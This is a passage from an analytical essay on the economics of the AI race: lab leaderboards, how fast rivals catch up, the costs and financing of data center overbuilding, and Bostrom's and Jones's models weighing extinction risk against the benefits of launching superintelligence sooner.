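| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.7 |

Some of these changes may not be real. Grok 4 beat o3 by less than a fifth of a point, while the margin of error on each score spans about ten points. Even so, a company whose lead is too small to measure is not far ahead of its rivals.

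Anthropic took first place on Artificial Analysis' index on June 9, 2026, and also led in July, August, September and late October. Artificial Analysis reported in July that Anthropic's lead had shrunk from four points to one in the first six weeks, while the number of laboratories with a model scoring above 50 had risen from two to six. The four newcomers were Meta, SpaceXAI (the maker of Grok) and two Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and Z AI. One day in late October, Google was eight points behind the leader, and the next day it took first place with Gemini 4 Carbon. By mid-November Anthropic was ahead again.

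Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a good test of how fast others can follow. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts their average lag behind the best closed models at four months in early 2026, up from three months in an October 2025 estimate. The lag is longer in some fields, such as hacking and other cyber skills, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates it at six to seven months. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported in August that a British government institute had estimated four to seven months.

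Following also seems to take much less compute than leading. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026 with a score of 148.2, close to the 150.0 of GPT-5, then less than six months old. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, Moonshot trained it with about an eleventh of the compute used for GPT-5.

Followers look worse on harder tests. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced several of its tests and moved most of the index to questions that companies can't see in advance. The gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Moonshot had not yet released that model's weights, and the best models that people could download were 26 points behind. The wider gap suggests that the older scores made followers look closer than they were. It doesn't show that the leaders pulled away that month, since only the tests had changed.

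### Meta's attempt to catch up

Meta is the best recent example of a rich company that was late. After releasing Llama 4 in April 2025, it released no new model for a year. It reorganized its AI work under a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and spent billions of dollars on staff and equipment, according to Kahn (2026). The unit's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 and ranked fourth, behind models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, in Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026).

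Three updates followed within five months. By August Meta was tied for third place among American laboratories, scoring 54 while the leading models scored 57 to 61, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026). 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026) reported that a version open only to selected partners reached third place overall in September, behind two Anthropic models.

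In October Meta released Muse Wonder, which it had trained at a gigawatt-scale data center called Prometheus. Fourteen months after starting its overhaul, the company said in *Muse Wonder* (2026) that it was now "pushing the frontier", which overstated its position. Muse Wonder scored 44 on the harder version of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), while the leader had scored 58 when that version launched in late October. A larger version, Muse Wonder Full, did have the top result on one of the index's nine tests.

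Meta got back into contention in little more than a year, but it has not taken the lead, and the billions it spent on recovering are part of the cost of being late with its models. Its experience is weaker evidence about being late with compute, because Meta had plenty. A company without a data center like Prometheus might have been stuck for the year or two that it takes to build one.

### If rivals can copy a breakthrough in months

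In his August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg warned against delaying American models by even a month. He also argued that competitors copy and absorb AI breakthroughs within months, according to Open Magazine's *Zuckerberg Warns China Could Overtake US in AI Race, Urges Faster Buildout*. These claims are in tension. If rivals can copy the leader's breakthrough within months, a late company can too, and it loses only those months.

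In Zuckerberg's three-or-five-year example, suppose a late company could rent the compute it needs and catch up in four months. At $400 billion a year, being late would cost it about $133 billion, less than the $200 billion cost of building two years too soon. Building early would then pay only if the chance of arrival in year three were above 60%, rather than 20%.

Zuckerberg could answer that companies can copy ideas but not data centers. That is a good reason to buy compute early, but it does little to show that releasing a model a month late endangers a company. Moonshot's results also suggest that a follower can manage with far fewer chips than the leader.

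Pichai's later comments also suggest that a company can start late and still succeed. Ten months after he called underinvesting the far greater risk, he said that all the big AI companies would do well and that some of the biggest winners might not exist yet. He pointed out that Google did not exist when the internet began (Lake, 2025, *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says there won't be just one winner*).

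### When AI does the research

The best reply is that companies could catch up because people did most of the research. Once AI can do it, a small lead could grow quickly. The leader would use its AI to build a better one, which would do still better research, while its rivals worked at closer to human speed.

Suppose the leader is four months ahead when its AI becomes good enough to make research ten times faster. In the four months before the follower has the same AI, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 40 months at the old speed. That is about the time between GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and the models of July 2026. If the follower then speeds up just as much, it stays four months behind, but those four months now contain ten times as much progress.

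A four-month lead could therefore matter much more than it does today, especially if the leader can use that time to do something its rivals can't reverse. The lead will grow in months as well only if the follower progresses more slowly than the leader did at the same stage. That could happen if the follower has less compute, or if the leader keeps its methods and its best AI to itself. A leader that sells its best models will find it harder to extend its lead, because its rivals can use them for their own research.

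The size of the speedup is uncertain. The AI Futures Project estimated that it would be 1.7-fold in November 2026, which would make a four-month lead equal to about seven months of progress at the old speed. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about whether the speedup could keep growing without more compute. If a shortage of chips for experiments is holding research back, extra AI researchers will help the leader much less, and a rival with more chips could overtake it.

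Some evidence suggests that leads have begun to widen. METR estimates that Anthropic had sped up, and Anthropic stayed in front for longer in 2026 than any company had in the previous year. Open-weight models also fell from three months behind to four, but both figures are rough averages, so a one-month change is weak evidence. Neither that change nor Anthropic's time in front shows that automated research was the cause.

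The evidence that leads are not widening is more direct. Four more laboratories came within ten points of the leader in the summer of 2026, when companies were already using AI heavily in their own research. Google went from eight points behind to first place with a single release. If automated research were already making small leads grow, catching up should have been getting harder.

Neither set of facts shows what will happen after AI takes over most of the research. The usual measure, how many months a follower is behind, could also miss the change, since the follower in the example above stays four months behind throughout. The gap in ability is the better sign, but public scores may understate it because a company can use its strongest model for research long before selling it.

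## What overbuilding costs and who pays

A company that builds too early still owns what it built, so it loses less than it spent. The size of the loss depends mostly on the chips. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) prices a typical campus for training AI at about $8.2 billion. The campus draws 200 megawatts, about as much electricity as 170,000 American homes. Chips and other computing equipment account for $5.6 billion, the building for $2.2 billion and power infrastructure for $0.4 billion. The building and the power connection can last for decades, but the computing equipment falls behind newer chips within a few years.

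### What two idle years cost

Suppose a company finishes this campus two years before it is needed. Assume that the equipment is useful for five years and the rest for 30, that each loses the same amount of value every year, and that financing costs 6.58% a year, the interest rate on the debt behind Meta's Hyperion data center. A more cautious company might put up the building and connect the power but wait to buy the equipment.

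| Cost of being two years early | Finished campus | Building and power only |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment losing value | $2.2 billion | none |
| Building and power losing value | $0.2 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Interest | $1.1 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Total | $3.5 billion | $0.5 billion |

The company with the finished campus loses more than 40% of what it paid, even if it later uses everything until it wears out. The cautious company loses about a seventh as much, and it has also done much of the slow work, since permits and grid connections can take several years. Meta's policy of staging sites is therefore cheap insurance, but it works only if the company can get chips quickly when it wants them.

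The table may underestimate how quickly equipment loses value. If better chips keep arriving and the old ones lose 40% of their remaining value each year, two idle years cost $3.6 billion in equipment instead of $2.2 billion.

Even so, by the table's figures, $200 billion would cover the cost of leaving about 11 gigawatts of capacity idle for two years. Amodei estimates that the whole industry was adding close to that much in 2026.

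Meta could also use spare machines for advertising or rent them out, as Zuckerberg told investors. Renting works well when one company has too much compute and the others have too little. But if several companies build for the same early date and superintelligence comes late, they will all be looking for customers at once, and rents and resale prices will fall just when they need the money.

Some companies have arranged protection against this. In September 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to a $6.3 billion deal with CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. Through early 2032, Nvidia must buy any data center capacity that CoreWeave can't sell. Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels* points out that Nvidia was in effect guaranteeing the future value of its own chips. That guarantee is worth least in a general slump, because Nvidia's sales would be falling too.

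### Paying from profits or from promises

Meta can probably afford to overbuild. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion and an operating profit of $13.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026. The profit would have been $22.9 billion without a legal settlement over young people's safety, according to *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). But capital spending rose to $34.9 billion from $19.4 billion a year earlier, and Meta expected to spend $135 billion to $145 billion over the full year. Its free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell from $10.6 billion to minus $2.1 billion.

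Meta could close that gap by building less, since its main business is still very profitable. But it no longer pays for its data centers entirely from incoming cash, and neither do its peers as a group. Van Nieuwerburgh expected capital spending by Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet to pass $800 billion in 2026, exceeding their combined operating cash flow for the first time. Wachter and Wachter argue in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that even the five largest American technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in line with this spending.

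Meta's Hyperion project shows how a rich company can build with other people's money. Meta sold 80% of the project to Blue Owl, a private credit firm, for about $2.5 billion. Their joint venture then borrowed $27 billion against the project, which is worth about $30 billion. Meta will rent the campus on five four-year leases from 2029 to 2049 and can leave at the end of any lease. If it leaves and the campus sells for less than an agreed minimum, Meta has to pay the difference.

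The guarantee cancels much of the option value of Meta's right to leave, because Meta would be most likely to leave when data centers were selling badly. The arrangement also costs more than ordinary borrowing. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates the extra interest at over $5 billion over the life of the debt. In return, Meta keeps both the future rent and the guarantee off its balance sheet for now. He cites Moody's, a credit rating agency, which estimates that the largest cloud companies have about $970 billion of lease commitments, of which $660 billion doesn't appear on their balance sheets. An investor who looks only at reported debt will therefore underestimate what overbuilding could cost these companies.

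Anthropic has much less to fall back on. Its third-quarter revenue rose 47% to $17 billion, but it slipped back into an operating loss, according to Euronews' *Anthropic swings to loss as massive compute bill looms over IPO* (2026). Fortune's November report on the filing put that loss at $567 million. The net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. The net loss is therefore weak evidence of whether Anthropic had bought too much compute.

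Anthropic had promised $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, with another $150 billion to $175 billion in expected compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The $895.4 billion equals about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Some of the payments run to 2045, and $213.8 billion of the total carries conditions or rights to cancel, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). The rest, which has no such conditions or rights, equals about ten years of revenue at the same rate.

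If Anthropic's revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, it would pass $300 billion a year by the third quarter of 2027, and the company could pay its bills comfortably. If revenue stopped growing, payments on the $895 billion would take about $47 billion of its $68 billion in annual revenue, even if they were spread evenly to 2045, and they probably come sooner. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers, unlike Anthropic, can leave at any time. Amodei avoided the $1 trillion-a-year order that he feared would bankrupt the company, but Anthropic still needs rapid growth.

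OpenAI made a similar bet in late 2025, with even less revenue behind it.

### Who pays when the company can't

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a public credit rating, and Van Nieuwerburgh doubts that either could finance large data centers alone. They rent compute from bigger companies that can borrow more easily. If OpenAI or Anthropic failed, its suppliers would be left with the machines and the unpaid bills. Altman's assurance that other companies would carry on is too optimistic, because some of those companies would bear OpenAI's losses.

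Lenders also bear a growing share of the risk. In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone set up a company to borrow $35 billion, buy chips and lease them to Anthropic, according to Chicago Booth. The lenders depend on Anthropic's rent and on chips that will be worth much less in a few years.

Heavy borrowing also leaves little room for error. A project worth $30 billion with $27 billion of debt has only $3 billion of its owners' money in it, so a 10% fall in value wipes the owners out. Lenders bear any further losses, unless a company such as Meta has guaranteed the value. *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%*, a Chinese summary of a podcast interview with Van Nieuwerburgh, puts the debt in such structures at about $1.4 trillion, with banks holding roughly half. Pension funds and property trusts own some of the other claims, according to Columbia Business School's *Financial risk hiding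 inside AI boom*. People with savings in those pension funds can therefore lose money on data centers they did not choose to invest in.

*Financing the AI boom* (2026), a January bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which the world's central banks own, judged the risks to financial stability "moderate". But it also warned that the boom could last only if AI firms met high expectations for their earnings, and that share prices were far above what debt markets implied. Companies have since borrowed much more. That summer, PREA Quarterly (2026), a magazine for property investors, went back to a researcher who had warned of eroding collateral and cash flows too small to cover the debts. The researcher was less worried about many loans falling due together, because companies had started selling bonds to finance data centers, but the mismatch between long debts and short-lived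 assets remained.

Electricity customers could pay too. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the United States will complete 183 gigawatts of data centers by 2032, which would use roughly as much electricity as all American homes do now. Utilities recover the cost of new power plants and lines over decades. If a data center closes after five years, the utility will have to recover the remaining cost from its other customers, unless the contract makes the data center's owner pay.

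The best recent estimate of the effect on the whole economy is fairly reassuring. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to compare the actual economy with one in which data center spending stayed on its earlier trend. The extra spending reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026, but it raised GDP by only about 0.3% because most of the equipment came from abroad. Including the stock market gains that came with the boom, the effect was about 0.6%.

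If the AI buildout stopped and the stock gains vanished, growth in the model would be about half a percentage point lower the next year and a quarter point lower the year after, well short of a recession. But half a percent of American GDP is about $170 billion, close to Zuckerberg's figure of a couple of hundred billion, and people who own no AI shares would bear much of that loss.

The true effect could be worse. Furman warns in *What If?* that the model used in his simulations handles the financial system poorly and can understate the effects of a shock. It would miss an event such as a wave of defaults on data center debt.

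The boom may also be reducing other investment already. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centers fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, and spending on building factories fell 22% in a year. Furman's account suggests that AI is part of the reason, because extra demand in an economy already at full employment pushes up interest rates. Companies that overbuild don't take into account the factories that other firms don't build as a result.

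### What railways and fiber left behind

A common defense of investment booms is that investors lose their money but society keeps what they built. Railways and fiber-optic cables are the usual examples, and Zuckerberg cited both. After a railway went bankrupt, its tracks could carry trains for a new owner, who had often bought them cheaply. After the dot-com crash, telecom companies could leave a cable unused for ten years and switch it on when there was traffic.

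Van Nieuwerburgh expects the AI boom to cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or about 3.6% of GDP a year. That is a larger share than he gave in the podcast for the railways between 1870 and 1890 (about 2.2%) or the internet and fiber boom (about 1.1%).

But only about a third of the spending on a campus goes on things that last. The rest buys short-lived equipment such as chips. If a crash came three years after a company bought its chips, a new owner would get perhaps two more years of use from them. If demand took ten years to recover, society would have to buy the chips again.

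The part that lasts is still large, since a third of 3.6% is 1.2% of GDP a year, about the size of the whole fiber boom. New power lines and substations could be useful to factories and homes, but the buildings are more specialized. Racks of older servers drew 5 to 10 kilowatts each, while racks of AI chips can draw well over 100 and often need liquid cooling. Many existing data centers can't take such racks without major refitting, and today's buildings may need the same for the chips of 2036. Training campuses can also be far from the people who use AI, which makes them less suitable for services that need quick responses.

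Society would also keep the research and the models trained on the chips, or at least the models whose weights are public. These cost nothing to copy, but people would still need working chips to run the models. The railway comparison is therefore a stronger argument for spending on power and buildings than for spending on chips, where most of the money goes.

### How much would be worth building

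All of these costs might be small next to what AI could produce. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is an economic model of how much the world should invest if AI can automate most work. In the model, money buys "effective compute", which includes better algorithms as well as more chips. More effective compute lets AI automate more tasks and do each one more efficiently. Output rises, and some of it pays for more compute and research. The model calculates the investment path that maximizes consumption over time, giving less weight to consumption further in the future.

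A rough calculation shows why this reasoning can favor enormous investment. If $10 trillion of compute could do half the work for which the world's workers earn $50 trillion a year, it would produce $25 trillion of value a year and pay for itself in about five months. Anyone sure of this should build as fast as factories can make the chips.

The result depends heavily on the investor being sure. If the compute lasts five years, the investment breaks even at an 8% chance of success, ignoring interest and running costs. At 5%, it would be better to spend less at first and see what the compute can do. *GATE*'s standard version assumes perfect foresight, so the investor knows in advance how much work a given amount of compute will automate. An optional version adds uncertainty, which Epoch AI expects to lead to more moderate investment.

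*GATE* also assumes that AI progress depends mainly on compute, and it leaves out the supply and quality of data. It makes rapid expansion costly, so investment can't jump to its ideal level overnight. But it has a single planner investing on everyone's behalf. Real companies collect only part of the benefit from their research, which gives them a reason to invest too little. One of *GATE*'s optional settings allows for this. Real companies also spend money duplicating one another's models, which a single planner would never do. The planner maximizes consumption, with no allowance for catastrophe.

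*GATE* can show that spending trillions would make sense if AI will automate most work, but not that AI will do so or that any particular company would earn its money back. The level of investment doesn't show this either. Wachter and Wachter work backwards from planned spending and find that it implies a boom raising productivity in the AI sector by a factor of about 2.7. Investors would have to believe in such a boom, but they could be wrong, as they were about the railways.

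### Too much or too little by December 2026

In late 2026 there was more evidence of a shortage than of a glut. Google couldn't meet demand for its cloud services. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that prices had climbed for inputs such as memory chips. According to Fortune, Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. A company with too much compute wouldn't need those contracts, so the loss looks more like a cost of ordering too little.

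Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) looked at Anthropic's expansion and concluded that financing was also unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. That is good news for a company worried about being late, but it means lenders weren't doing much to stop anyone from overbuilding. Fortune's *AI data center boom sparks fears of glut amid lending frenzy* (December 2025) had already described leases that let technology companies limit the liabilities on their balance sheets.

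The argument that companies are building too much depends on what they have ordered for later years. Gerut reports that analysts expected technology companies to spend $790 billion on infrastructure in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027. If this spending is split between equipment and buildings as it is on Van Nieuwerburgh's campus, what the companies build in those two years will lose about $290 billion in value each year. To get their money back, they will have to earn that much each year on top of what they spend on electricity, staff and interest.

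The $100 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic were taking in by July would cover at most about a third of that. Advertising and ordinary cloud services will cover some of the rest, but AI revenue probably has to keep growing very fast. It has room to grow, since Carollo and colleagues found that most firms were using AI lightly or not at all. But they also found only small effects on productivity so far, which gives those firms less reason to increase their use quickly.

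The shortage is the better evidence about the compute companies ordered in 2024 and 2025, and it suggests they ordered too little. It is weak evidence about their 2026 orders, which are much larger and will mostly arrive in 2027 and 2028. For those orders, a slowdown in revenue would matter more than a slowdown in AI progress, because companies will have to pay for the compute whether or not anyone builds superintelligence.

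## What humanity loses by waiting

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence could cure disease and stop people from aging, each year of waiting would mean tens of millions of preventable deaths. This is the moral version of the asymmetry argument, which Pichai hinted at in his Paris speech. Here the danger of going too fast is that somebody launches a superintelligence that kills everyone, and idle data centers hardly matter.

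The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to draw attention to the dangers of superintelligent AI, has also worked out the case for hurrying in unusual detail. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) looks for the launch date that would be best for people alive today. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist now or will exist whatever we decide. The impersonal view also counts possible future people, so the loss from extinction includes all the lives that would have followed.

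### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to heart surgery, while some critics compare it to Russian roulette. Without an operation, a patient with severe heart disease may have only months to live. The operation could kill the patient, but if it works it brings many more years in better health. Bostrom thinks everyone alive is in a similar position, because without a cure for aging they will all die within a few decades.

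His first calculation compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left to live. Bostrom assumes that after a successful launch everyone would have the same yearly chance of dying as a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

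(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

This holds for any risk below about 97%.

The limit depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good. The limit also depends on everyone getting the treatment. If one person in a hundred got it and the rest kept their 40 years, average life expectancy would be 53.6 years and the limit would drop to about 25%.

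Bostrom doesn't recommend accepting a 97% risk. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that it could be "highly misleading" to call such a risk acceptable, because the calculation only measures the effect on life expectancy. It also leaves out the most obvious alternative, launching later.

### Waiting for a safer launch

In Bostrom's second model, delaying the launch is like putting off a heart operation in the hope of finding a better surgeon. Safety research lowers the risk of a catastrophic launch each year, but people go on dying of other causes in the meantime. The table shows the wait that gives people the longest life expectancy. At 10% progress a year, each year of research removes a tenth of the remaining risk.

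| Safety progress per year | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

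Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and safety research makes steady but modest progress. If research makes almost no progress, people die during the wait and the launch is hardly any safer. If research moves very quickly, most of the danger is gone within a year or two, so there is little reason to wait longer.

### Whether to wait another year

The reasoning behind the table comes down to a simple rule. Suppose a launch today would cause a catastrophe with probability p, a share m of the population dies each year, and another year of safety work would lower the risk by d. Someone alive today survives an immediate launch with probability 1 − p. If the launch is a year away, that person has to survive the year and then the launch. Waiting gives the better chance when

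(1 − m) × (1 − p + d) > 1 − p.

Because m is small, this is very nearly the same as

d > m × (1 − p).

Waiting another year is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than the yearly death rate times the chance of surviving a launch. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year. If launching now carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, the threshold is 0.75% × 0.8, or 0.6 percentage points. The death rate is multiplied by 0.8 because the people who die during the wait would have had only an 80% chance of surviving an immediate launch.

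| Catastrophe risk today | Fall in risk that justifies a year's wait | Share of the risk that research must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.74 points | 74% |
| 5% | 0.71 points | 14% |
| 20% | 0.60 points | 3% |
| 50% | 0.38 points | 0.75% |

Someone who thinks a launch has a 20% chance of killing everyone should wait if a year of research would remove just 3% of that risk, while someone who puts the chance at 1% should wait only if the research would remove three quarters of it. People who agree about how many die each year can therefore disagree about waiting because they estimate the risk of a launch differently.

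Bostrom's formula subtracts 0.07 points from the threshold, because people who survive the wait have also had another year of ordinary life. More importantly, it uses a death rate of 2.5% a year instead of 0.75%, which raises the threshold at 20% risk to about 1.9 points.

He chose 2.5% because people with a constant one-in-40 chance of dying each year live for another 40 years on average. But the real chance rises with age, and most people alive today are fairly young, so far fewer will die next year than in the 2060s. A 2.5% death rate would mean about 200 million deaths next year, more than three times the real number.

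This makes short waits look much more harmful than they are. With a 20% risk and 10% progress a year, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of eight months. With a death rate of 0.75%, the same formula gives about 11 years, or somewhat less after allowing for the aging of today's population. With a 5% risk and the same rate of progress, it would still favor launching at once. So the moral case for hurrying is much weaker than Bostrom's table suggests if the risk is around 20%, but it still holds if the risk is low.

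The simple rule assumes that a successful launch saves everyone immediately. If superintelligence could prevent only half of all deaths, the threshold at 20% risk would be 0.3 points. The rule also treats all deaths alike, which is reasonable if everyone who survives gets 1,400 years. But if superintelligence cured diseases without slowing aging, most of the people it saved would be old and would gain only a few years, while a catastrophe would take about 40 years from the average person.

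The rule covers only the next year, so it could favor launching just before a breakthrough in safety research. It leaves out wars and pandemics that could kill people during the wait, which are reasons to hurry. It also assumes that researchers learn something useful in the extra year and that no competitor launches first. It gives no weight to future generations.

### Discounting and better lives

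People often care less about benefits far in the future. When Bostrom counts each future year for 3% less than the one before, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 undiscounted years. The 40 years that people already expect shrink much less, to about 18. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, the highest acceptable risk therefore falls from 97% to about 44%.

Discounting also lengthens the best wait. With a 20% risk and 10% progress a year, a 3% discount raises it from eight months to 2.6 years. But superintelligence might make life better as well as longer. If life after the launch is twice as good, launching at once is best, even with the 3% discount. When the improvement is large enough, discounting becomes a reason to hurry, because waiting delays the better life.

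Bostrom's last adjustment is for people who value their next ten years more than ten extra years in the distant future. Most people wouldn't flip a coin if heads doubled their remaining lifespan and tails killed them. With this caution included, the best wait in the same example is 1.1 years. If the risk starts at 50%, the best wait is 8.4 years, and the launch then still has about a 21% chance of killing everyone.

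### Giving priority to the worse off

The best launch date depends on how likely a person is to die soon. If launching now carries a 20% risk, someone with a 10% chance of dying this year should want to wait a year only if that would lower the risk by at least 8 percentage points. For a healthy 20-year-old, the threshold is less than 0.1 points.

Bostrom argues that a society that gives extra weight to the worse off should launch superintelligence earlier. People who are old or seriously ill may not live to see a safer launch, and people who are poor or miserable have less to lose if it goes wrong and more to gain if it goes well. *Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence*, a short commentary on Bostrom's paper, adds that many Western politicians are old and so would have a personal interest in hurrying.

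Bostrom disagrees with the view that people who have lived to 70 have already had a full life, so society should worry more about the young, who could lose decades in a catastrophe, and wait longer. He thinks people who hold this view confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a year of life in exchange for excellent health. That is good evidence that old people value staying alive, but not that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to do so. Bostrom accepts that many would prefer a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but adds that young people may want an earlier one for their parents' sake, so the two concerns may roughly cancel out.

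### Moving fast, then pausing

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have a system that is ready to launch, because researchers can then test that system and use it to help with their work. He expects progress to slow again as they run out of easier problems.

In one of his scenarios, the system is five years away and safety research removes 5% of the risk each year until then. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for 3.6 months, 25% a year for the following year, 5% a year for the next five years, and 2% a year after that. If the risk is 50% today, it will be about 39% when the system is ready. The best plan is then to pause for 1.3 years before launching, which brings the risk down to about 20%. If the risk is 20% today, the best pause is about nine months.

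The length of the best pause in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* depends largely on his assumptions. Two answers, 3.6 months and 1.3 years, recur because his two periods of fast progress end at those points. If fast progress lasted three years, the best pause would often be longer too. The more general lesson, that a year of waiting is most useful when safety research is moving fastest, is easier to accept.

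Bostrom also considers the case where humanity can speed up development, and sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In the same scenario, with a 50% risk today, the best plan is to skip the five years of development and go straight to the 1.3-year pause. The launch then has about a 26% chance of catastrophe instead of 20%, but it comes five years earlier.

The case for hurrying is weaker with a realistic death rate. Leaving aside deaths during the pause, which are the same in both plans, someone who hurries has about a 74% chance of surviving to enjoy superintelligence. Someone who takes the extra five years has a 70% chance with Bostrom's death rate, but a 77% chance with the real rate of 0.75%. Discounting and the promise of a better life could still justify hurrying, but saving lives alone would not.

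Bostrom warns that a real pause could do harm. If it came too early, people might refuse to pause again when it mattered. It could also push AI work into secret or military programs, or turn into a permanent ban. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, leading to a dangerous jump in AI capabilities when it ended. He concludes that his models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

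### Counting future people

Bostrom had reached a very different conclusion in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), where he considered the impersonal view. He argued that an enormous number of people could live if humanity spread beyond Earth, and that extinction would be a far greater loss than delay because it would eliminate that whole future rather than a small part of it.

If the future could last a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would use up 1% of it. An extra percentage point of extinction risk would reduce the future's expected length by the same amount. Bostrom concluded that lowering the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. On this view, almost any wait is worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely.

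The main reason to hurry is then that something else might destroy humanity first. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the danger of launching against this background danger. The resulting waiting rule is the same, except that the yearly chance of extinction from other causes replaces the yearly death rate. If that chance is 0.1%, the threshold at 20% risk is 0.08 percentage points instead of 0.6. Binder was still surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. The impersonal view therefore sets a much stricter test for launching, but it doesn't rule out every risky launch.

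*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out the impersonal view, which Bostrom had planned to include but deferred to future work that he said "might never get done". His two papers don't contradict each other, because they address different moral questions. But a reader who knows only the later one could easily miss how much its conclusions depend on leaving out future generations.

### How much risk faster growth is worth

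Superintelligence could also make people much richer. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk that would justify. In the working-paper version, Jones (2023) supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance of killing everyone each year people use it.

Americans' attitudes to risk imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what the average American consumes in a year. A 1% chance of death is therefore as bad as losing about 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gained from growth, so it makes sense to start. A 2% chance of extinction is as bad as losing 12%, so it is better not to start. Jones says these risk figures are "completely made up", but they show how sensitive the answer is to the level of risk.

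As people get richer, extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so at some point they should stop using the AI. When to stop depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, it is best to use the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer but carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If each doubling adds half as much as the one before, it is best to use the AI for only four and a half years, which makes people 57% richer and carries a 4% chance of extinction.

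Jones also worked out the largest risk worth taking if all the danger comes at the moment of launch.

| Value of each doubling of income | 10% growth | Infinite income | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost the same as the last | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Half the last | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| A quarter of the last | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the lower two rows, even infinite income justifies only a small risk, because there is a limit to how much better money can make a person's life. That limit doesn't apply to longer lives. If AI halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk rises above 25%. Economists usually assume that extra income loses value faster than in the top row. If they are right, prosperity alone can't justify much risk, and the moral case for hurrying depends on medicine.

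Jones found that giving more weight to the distant future lowers the acceptable risk towards zero if AI only makes people richer, much as *Astronomical Waste* would suggest. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk above 90%, because every future generation would live longer.

This result depends on the choice being between launching AI now and never having it. If humanity can wait for a safer launch, later generations will get their longer lives anyway, and taking a 90% risk today would gain them almost nothing. Jones acknowledges that delay may be best while safety work can still lower the risk. Houlden's 2024 extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds the option to pause. After correcting an error in the code in 2025, Houlden found that pausing was best in some cases.

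### Objections to the moral view

Some of Bostrom's critics reject his starting point. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, reads the paper as mostly favoring a rush, and in *Full speed ahead* he calls accelerating AI under present circumstances "abhorrent". A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compared the person-affecting view to the outlook of someone who would kill others to stay alive. The commenter argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled humanity's survival on any slim chance of immortality.

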